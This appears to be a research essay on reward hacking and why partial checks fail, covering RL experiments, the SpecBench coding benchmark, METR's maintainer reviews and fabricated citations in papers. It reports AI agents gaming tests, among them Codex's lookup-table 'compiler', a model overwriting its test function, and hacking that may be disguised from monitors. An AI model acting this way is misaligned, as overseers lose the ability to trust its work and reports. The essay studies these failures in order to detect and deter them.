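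Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although accuracy hardly improved, so the missing text can't fully explain the reward hacking. They retrained in only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

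Wen and colleagues said they limited information by design because real evaluators also work with limited information, which is true of many real checks. However, the paper had presented its training as standard practice, and the question-answering results mostly show what happens when neither the producer nor the scorer has the source. The programming result is less open to this criticism because its score came from real tests. But about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

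### A controlled test of premise 3

Training the same model on a weak and a strong version of a check is a cleaner way to test whether selection on a partial check favours gamed work. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with short Python exercises and registered the main predictions in advance. Each exercise came with about three tests, and a later project added roughly a hundred more. One group of models earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the added ones. Both groups started from the same small model and trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five runs per group.

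The weak tests rewarded wrong work. Models trained on them received 8.37 points more reward than the other group. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from this experiment that failed the added tests and judged about 48% to be actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the added tests.

The damage was much smaller than the extra reward suggests. On exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also ran two other model families for 800 steps and found no growth in this share, though the experiment on one of them was too small to rule out a rise of a few points.

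Premise 3 therefore holds only in part. Selection on the weak tests let wrong programs through and rewarded them, but it did not make them more common. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. By that account, most of these programs were mistakes rather than gaming.

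This is because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one. When a batch contains both, they tie, as in the drafts example, and the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the batches with any passing program, every program that passed failed the added tests, so all the reward went to suspect work. Even that did not lead to growth at this scale. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks, and cites work in which the problem grows with the length of the code.

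Other experiments have found rapid growth in gaming during training. In *Steering RL Training*, the model Qwen3-4B could earn its reward by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. In every observed run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps. It ended up doing so 79% of the time in the evaluation.

The difference is probably that this trick works on every problem, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass one of Zhang's exercises earns nothing on the next. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that training outcomes depend less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one of those studies, a model's score on a set of maths problems rose from about 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions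 were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 76%.

Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful than errors it can't. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies such errors by building them into checks. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the check accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The model's real success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

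Gaming doesn't always take over, even when a loophole earns reward on every problem. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that models able to alter the code that tests them learned to tamper with it in only 2 of 8 runs with reinforcement learning alone. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it was harder than expected to make models game them through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes over, and that the timing varies even between repeated runs of the same training.

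### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record whether gaming has taken over if the record contains no information about correctness beyond the check's own verdicts.

A partial check gives the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training therefore proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record, so an alarm based on that record would go off just as often without gaming as with it. Even when gaming is known to exist, the record can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so no correction based only on the record can guarantee less gaming without also risking fewer correct answers. Collecting more verdicts from the same check doesn't remove these limits.

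The proof treats every accepted answer as possibly wrong, but a person who reads the answers has more information. Tan could see that returning zero was not a solution just by looking at the cowbell program. However, reading the answers is an additional check that takes more work.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on these partial audits reduced gaming and increased correctness. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the incentive created by the original reward. So the argument depends heavily on premise 4, because a client who can afford reliable audits can use them to reduce gaming.

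### Is a chance of being caught enough?

A commenter on Wentworth's halting post thinks delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. This fits how employers often audit only a few expense claims.

Whether this works depends on what the producer stands to gain. Let d be the probability of detection, R the reward for gaming that goes undetected, P the penalty for gaming that the client detects, and H the average reward for honest work. Gaming pays if

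(1 − d)R − dP > H,

which is the same as d < (R − H)/(R + P). With R = 1 and H = 0.6, gaming pays when d is below 0.4 if there is no penalty, and below 0.2 if P = 1. That supports the commenter, because a client who catches one gamed report in four and penalises it would already have made gaming unprofitable.

If three of the references are false and the charity opens ten, d is 0.43, which is just enough to deter gaming without any penalty. If only one is false, d falls to 0.17, and gaming is still worthwhile for the producer even with a penalty of 1, provided that one false reference is enough to earn the full reward. The risk of being caught therefore deters extensive gaming more than slight gaming.

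A partial check also deters gaming better on easy tasks. If honest work always earned the full reward, H would equal R and any chance of detection would deter gaming. But if honest attempts succeed only one time in ten, gaming remains the better choice until the check catches 90% of gamed work (d = 0.9), or 45% with a penalty of P = 1.

The condition applies to a model in training even if the model doesn't anticipate detection, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same set of arithmetic experiments as the "python" trigger, the model did not exploit an error that gave a reward only half the time. This fits the condition, since gaming earned about 0.5 on average and honest work could earn more once the model was good at the task.

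Random spot checks can therefore be useful in training. According to the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, if a check's errors are random, learning proceeds at a rate proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong work accepted) − (share of correct work rejected).

A checker who opens ten references passes 57% of the reports that contain three false ones and rejects no sound reports, so J is 0.43. Training on that check would be slower than training on a perfect one, but it would still favour sound reports.

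Many checks used in training are fixed rather than random. If a fixed set of tests accepts a wrong program once, it will accept it every time, so d is zero for that program. If the charity always opened the first ten references, a model trained on its verdicts could learn to put the weak ones further down.

Detection also has to affect the reward. If the charity discovers a false reference a year later, it can stop using the system, but the training that led the system to produce false references is already over. Unless the developer collects complaints about such errors and trains on them, d is zero for the purposes of training.

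Large, rare penalties also work differently in training than they do on people. With d = 0.01 and P = 100, gaming has a negative average reward, and a person who knew about the penalty would probably stay honest. But a model learns only from what happens in training. In 50 gamed attempts, there is a 61% chance that no penalty occurs, and until one does, every gamed attempt reinforces the gaming.

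Penalties help when detection is reliable. In *Countdown-Code*, subtracting a fixed penalty for detected hacking brought the hacking rate below 20%. Larger penalties worked better, and the models kept improving at the real task. But unlike the experimenters, a client with an open-ended report often can't tell when a model has hacked.

Penalties can also change which kind of gaming survives. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour, and Deng and colleagues that intervening during training gives models an incentive to disguise their hacking. Suppose a model has two ways to game a task, one with a 50% chance of detection and one with a 5% chance. With R = 1 and P = 1, the first earns 0 on average and the second earns 0.9. If honest work earns 0.6, training will discourage the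 first and reinforce the second. Fewer cases will be detected, but gaming may not have become less common.

So d can fall during training even if the checker works just as hard. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators rejected about 59% of the model's wrong answers to the questions before it was trained on the task-specific score, but only 35% afterwards. The flaws that Chandna and colleagues found may have exaggerated that drop. If the full drop were real, and R and H were 1 and 0.6 as before, d would fall from well above the 40% needed to deter gaming without a penalty to below it.

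## Long codebases checked by tests and reviewers

An operating system kernel, the core program that everything else on a computer depends on, can have 110,000 lines of code. Someone who read 500 lines an hour would need 220 hours to read it once, and an agent could rewrite large parts of it the next day. Testing the new version usually takes far less time than reading it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues argue in *SpecBench* (2026) that once a codebase becomes too long for people to read, tests become the main check on it.

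Somebody still has to decide what to test, and an obvious way to do that is to go through the features one at a time. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a database that answers queries in the language SQL. A query can pick columns, join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, so four tests cover each feature once. But real queries often use several features together. Four features allow six pairs, four triples and one query that uses everything, which makes 11 combinations. In general, n features need n single tests but allow

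2ⁿ − n − 1

combinations of two or more. With 40 features, there are 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations in total.

Most of those combinations cause no trouble, because good design keeps the parts of a program from affecting each other. But to find the few that do, a tester has to know how the parts share data, which often requires reading the code.

### Visible and held-out tests

The SpecBench benchmark measures how much this matters. It has 30 programming tasks (although the paper's full list has 31 entries), each with a reference solution that passes every test. These solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the data format JSON to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, an agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each cover a single feature. It writes code, runs the tests and revises, often many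 times. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests, which the agent never sees, that combine these features the way a user would. For the database task, a held-out test might join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in one query.

The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap". They reason that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests.

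They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they ran with several other models. In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

The gap widens as programs get longer. It grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's abstract, and by 27 according to the body. The figure in the body is for the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. On that trend, the 90th-percentile gap would be about 50 points wider for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

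Size is a poor guide to any particular program, though. The trend has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs have features that interact heavily, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

The benchmark's design may also contribute to the trend, because the longer tasks have many more lines of code for each visible test.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
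|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

A client who wrote tests in proportion to the code might therefore see a smaller gap. The gap probably wouldn't disappear, because the number of combinations can grow faster than the code.

### The compiler that memorised its tests

The clearest case of gaming came from a task to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

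Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, builds on whichever candidate scores highest on the visible tests. The table scored higher than the compiler, so AIDE chose it, replacing a program that partly worked with one that didn't work at all.

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at every step and found that the typical gap never reached zero, while the worst gaps often grew as the search continued. The typical gap grew late in the search under AIDE and a simpler method that keeps revising one program. It stayed flatter under a method that also revises one program but keeps the best version so far.

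An earlier version of the study, in the paper's appendix, found a stronger effect. Agents had to speed up 43 routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Some of these tasks may not have been gamed, because doubling the speed of a routine that takes up 1% of training time is a real improvement that barely affects the total.

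### Inability or gaming

On the main benchmark, Zhao and colleagues treat a higher score on the visible tests than on the held-out ones as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They also found that this gap is larger for weaker models, which scored about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but worse on the held-out ones. A less able programmer could produce the same pattern without gaming the tests, because making features work together is harder than making each one work alone.

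The most common failure fits this explanation. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a join had created. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this failure is not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare.

But gaming needn't be deliberate. What matters is whether the score caused the failure, and there are several ways to find out.

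One way to tell whether an agent lacked the ability or the incentive to make features work together is to change the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap between the visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features but had had no incentive to. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly moved on several others, which looks more like inability. But harder visible tests can also lower the visible score, which narrows the gap without improving the program, so the held-out score alone would be a more reliable guide. Even a higher held-out score could have an innocent explanation, because the agent can also learn from the new tests what the client wants.

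A more direct comparison would give the same model the same specification and time, but no visible tests. If its programs did at least as well on the held-out tests, working towards the visible tests had no real benefit and might have done harm. If they did worse, the visible tests were helping, and the remaining gap would more likely reflect a lack of ability.

Comparing successive programs from one run also helps. With the compiler, the held-out score fell from 43% to zero while the visible score rose from 53% to 97%. Inability can explain a low held-out score, but it can't easily explain that fall. Counting such falls across all runs would show how often selection made a program worse.

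A gap between visible and held-out scores can also arise without any gaming of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under what they describe as continuous human supervision. Its developers had tested it on GCC's "torture" suite of over 900 programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two, and the torture suite doesn't test whether a compiler rejects these.

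Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking of the torture suite. It could equally be an ordinary oversight, since nothing shows that the developers would have added the error checks without a test suite. Invalid programs make up 61 of the 299 held-out tests for this task, so a compiler that ignored such errors for reasons other than gaming could lose 20 percentage points.

A gap of zero isn't reassuring on its own either. On the compiler task, AIDE's gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points, and the zeros came from compilers that didn't work. Zhao and colleagues add that even the held-out tests are finite and can't prove a program correct.

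The gap is therefore best understood as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. Better tests help narrow it when the agent is able to do the work but lacks the incentive. If the agent lacks the ability, it needs a smaller task or a better model.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Held-out tests still check only what a program does when it runs, but the people who maintain the code also need to understand it and change it later. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' judgement of patches (small changes to a codebase) with the results of automatic tests. Five models had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes 500 real problems from open-source projects and scores each patch with tests.

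Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, where developers normally do such reviews, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower before it. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would fail review, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

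These figures are based on the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this assumption by having maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

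A rejection doesn't show that a model gamed the tests. The same maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches, which other maintainers had accepted. A verbose patch may solve the problem, and one that breaks other code may just contain a mistake. To show gaming, a reviewer would have to connect the patch with the test score, for example by finding code that works only for the test inputs.

One of METR's results fits the idea that selection on tests favours whatever satisfies them. From older to newer models, maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, as one would expect if developers had improved their models on tests that miss part of what maintainers want. But METR calls the evidence weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard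 error of 12.1.

METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so later models might do better.

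The human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the tests missed a lot even on changes small enough for a maintainer to read in full.

The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would have needed to write a proper patch. METR doesn't compare the two in its main results, although the ratio would show directly whether checking a patch takes experts less time than writing one.

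### Review when the volume rises

METR's maintainers had agreed to read every patch they were given, but reviewers in a company may not have time for that once AI multiplies the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review, and merging it adds the change to the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

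The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. AI reviewers handled much of the additional review work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

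For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 after, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a person also rose, from about 39 to about 65. People reviewed more pull requests, but a smaller share of them. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

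He and colleagues found no sign that problems became more common, as they should have if careful review had been keeping out a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that got merged stayed about the same, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results count against a simple account in which human review collapses and quality falls as a result. The tests and AI reviewers may have caught enough of the problems, or the human reviews may not have been catching many before.

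The results can't rule out a slower decline in quality. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and are evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the study can't establish whether the fixes were to old code or new.

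Stable reverts are especially weak evidence about gaming, because gamed code passes the checks people use to find faults. The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, with many new repositories and no limit on spending on AI tools.

Each line of public code is also getting less attention from reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left roughly 1.4 in pull requests with traces of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.8 in the rest (46%).

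Over the same period, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700, or 2.8 times as many. Multiplying this increase by the fall in the comment rate suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of pull requests, but it matches the steady three commented reviews a month in the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers seem to be giving about as much attention as before, spread over far more code.

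Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention. Their line counts include files that a program generated or that developers copied from elsewhere, which reviewers may reasonably skip. Their method also misses AI use that leaves no trace, so the pull requests without traces probably include some AI-written code. The share of these pull requests with any human review stayed close to 80%.

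### Who bears the cost

AI reduces the author's work, but someone still has to check that the code is right. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there. Of those asked to compare their reviews with the time before AI, 60% said they received overly large changes more often, and 13% said less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. For subtly incorrect code, the figures were 40% and 26%.

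One interviewee described an AI-written fix for an email product. It solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail almost all of the time, and the team noticed this only after merging it. Tests of single features miss this kind of interaction between features.

Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who hadn't, perhaps because those with the most reviews to do are the most likely to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster.

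Outside that company, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey also asked whether they would accept various human-written and AI-written changes without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. The largest difference was for refactors, which restructure code without changing what it does. While 52.3% said they probably would accept a human-written refactor, only 19.7% said so for an AI-written one. Their caution makes sense, because tests can confirm that a refactor leaves behaviour unchanged only for the behaviour they cover. But the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the difference may overstate the effect of AI authorship.

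Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when code arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or an owner. To avoid this work, many reviewers set conditions before they start. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, and 57% want a clear description of the change.

A clear description of a code change used to be some evidence that the author understood the code, but an AI tool can now write one. Newman and colleagues found that 47% of reviewers thought descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less common, while 20% thought they had become more common. Yet 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. Requiring a description is therefore a weaker check on the author's understanding than it was, even if nobody set out to game the requirement.

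### Asking people to explain the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking understanding directly, through "comprehension audits" at companies that develop the most advanced AI, where models already write most of the new code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it in advance. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting where they must explain in depth, without help from AI, the work's design, its implementation and how they produced it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

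The paper illustrates this with an invented team whose software runs experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team's leader says that the software leaves out runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, the team finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A failed run could therefore beat a completed one on scores that were never measured. The tests had passed and a person had reviewed every pull request.

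Auditors would look at only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if 25% of cases fail, and 90 if 5% do. Because rare failures take many audits to find, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also use warning signs, such as a drop in the number of review comments, to decide where to look.

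An audit could expose some gaming that tests miss. For example, anyone explaining how the 2,900-line compiler works would have to reveal that it is a lookup table. But the audit tests people's understanding, and people can understand work that is wrong. In the paper's other worked example, an engineer repeats a suspicious benchmark run and discards the first result without a sound reason. The team still passes the audit because the engineer understands what was done.

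No company has tried the scheme yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria need refinement and that few organisations could supply qualified auditors. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check their work more carefully, which may be optimistic if audits are rare. If a company produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and auditors choose 17 at random, each contribution has a 1.7% chance of selection. Staff face no personal penalty if their work fails an audit, so the deterrent would depend on how much they want to avoid delaying a release.

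## Research reports and fabricated citations

A client can run a program to see what it does, but nobody can run a research report. The reader has to compare it with its sources and with other evidence on the subject. Suppose a new draft of the breakfast report claims that free breakfasts raised attendance by eight per cent, and cites a trial. The charity could ask five questions about this claim, roughly in order of cost:

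1. Does the source exist? Searching for the title takes about a minute, and the trial turns up.
2. Does it support the sentence? Reading the trial takes half an hour. It did find a rise of eight per cent, but only among pupils who often missed school.
3. Is it a fair choice? A day of searching turns up five similar trials, four of which found no effect.
4. Does the conclusion follow? The report recommends breakfasts as the best way to raise attendance. Judging that takes someone who knows what the alternatives cost and achieve.
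5. What is missing? The report never mentions that some schools closed their breakfast clubs because they couldn't staff them. No reference leads to this fact, so the checker has to know it already or stumble on it, and the search has no obvious end.

The claim passes the first check but has problems at every later one. A program can do most of the first check for all sixty references in minutes. Yet in academic publishing, often nobody has done it, even though experts review papers before publication.

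### Papers that passed review with invented references

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each reviewed by three to five researchers. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, then scanned 4,841 of them. It found 100 citations, in 53 papers, that its staff judged to be fabricated.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Some came with a working link to an unrelated paper, which would satisfy a reader who clicked but didn't read. Ansari argues that such combinations explain why reviewers missed the fabrications. But one reference gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe, and a simpler explanation for those is that probably nobody read them.

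In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked at all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major conferences on language technology, and found 295 with at least one fabricated citation, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Their program compared cited titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which they checked by hand. The program mainly checked citations that mentioned these conferences or the preprint site arXiv, so the true number is probably higher.

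Medicine has the same problem. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them (*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, 2026). According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

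### Why the counts differ so much

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a far larger estimate, that four collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues also used one of the four, PubMed Central, so the results for that archive can be compared fairly directly. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the two methods side by side in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

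| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a DOI or PubMed number | 111 million, with or without such an identifier |
| What counts | The identifier leads to a different work, and no major database has the title | No major database has the title, beyond the share of such cases before AI writing tools |
| Type of result | Individual references, after filtering and manual validation | A statistical excess |
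| Result for PubMed Central | 4,046 in just over three years | 8,140 in August 2025 |

The second method yields twice as many fabrications for one month as the first does for three years. This is partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which left out about 28 million of the 125.6 million they had collected. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications were probably among those 28 million. Topaz and colleagues also required two signs of fabrication before they counted a reference.

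Zhao and colleagues don't label any particular reference as fabricated. Even before 2023, their program failed to match a small share of references because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. They treat that share as normal and attribute the later increase to AI. Their estimate would therefore be too high if anything else made references harder to match after 2022, such as authors citing more reports that the databases don't cover. The PubMed Central figure also comes from a random tenth of recent papers, and the annual total assumes the trend up to August continued until December.

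The two methods give closer results when the unit is papers. The *Lancet* count of one paper in 458 is about 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points, about seven times as much. Both studies found steep growth, but the *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum and Zhao's figure as a rough estimate.

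### A one-minute check that is nobody's job

The papers in Sakai and colleagues' data cite 42 works on average. At a minute per reference, authors could look up a list of that length in 42 minutes. If the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 had lists of the same length, looking up every reference would have taken the conference about 15,000 hours.

The check therefore takes little effort for authors and a lot for the conference, but authors have little reason to make it if nobody else will. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. If four reviewers did look up the references, they would all do the same work without knowing it.

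Later checks miss most fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who reject some papers but don't systematically audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there after publication. Topaz told the news site ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

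Even if each citation takes little effort to check, that doesn't help unless someone has to check it. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 of them.

The AI system can also do the check itself. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Between 5% and 18% didn't work, depending on the model. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a second experiment, three models had a tool for testing links and could revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and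 from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it. In a sample of these, most were live or merely blocked.

The model also has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. A model can also replace a dead link with any live page, which would pass the tool's check even if the page doesn't support the sentence.

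### What false alarms cost

Looking up a reference takes a minute when the search succeeds. When it fails, the checker still has to find out whether the work is missing from the databases, is cited under a misspelt title or doesn't exist.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for fabricated citations in computing education research. They used programs and some manual coding to select 464 of 113,588 references for a closer search. Only 30 of the 464 (6.5%) were fabricated, and these appeared in 14 papers. If each candidate took ten minutes to check, finding one fabrication would take about two and a half hours.

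Many of the false alarms came from the records the programs relied on. Denny and colleagues hand-coded 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's record. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the paper but garbled in the publisher's database, often because of a special character in a name. Another 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference. False alarms matter more now that some venues punish fabrication. arXiv, for instance, has proposed long bans, so a careless accusation could seriously harm an author.

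The 30 confirmed cases are also a minimum. Denny and colleagues couldn't match 73,968 references to the publisher's records, and they investigated only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue. Thirteen of the 30 were entirely invented, and the other 17 attached false details, always including false authors, to a real title. Checking only whether the title exists would miss those 17.

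Software for detecting fabricated references has the same difficulties. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a false identifier.

| Tool | Problems found, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
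| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

Flagging every reference would have given a precision of 32%, slightly better than HalRef's. The other tools look more useful in the test than they would on ordinary papers, because nearly a third of the test references were bad, far more than is normal. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fabricated. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch 26 of those 27 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The test used only three documents, and some of the errors arose in extracting references from PDFs, so the real false-alarm rate could be much lower, but it would have to be about 200 times lower before half the warnings were right.

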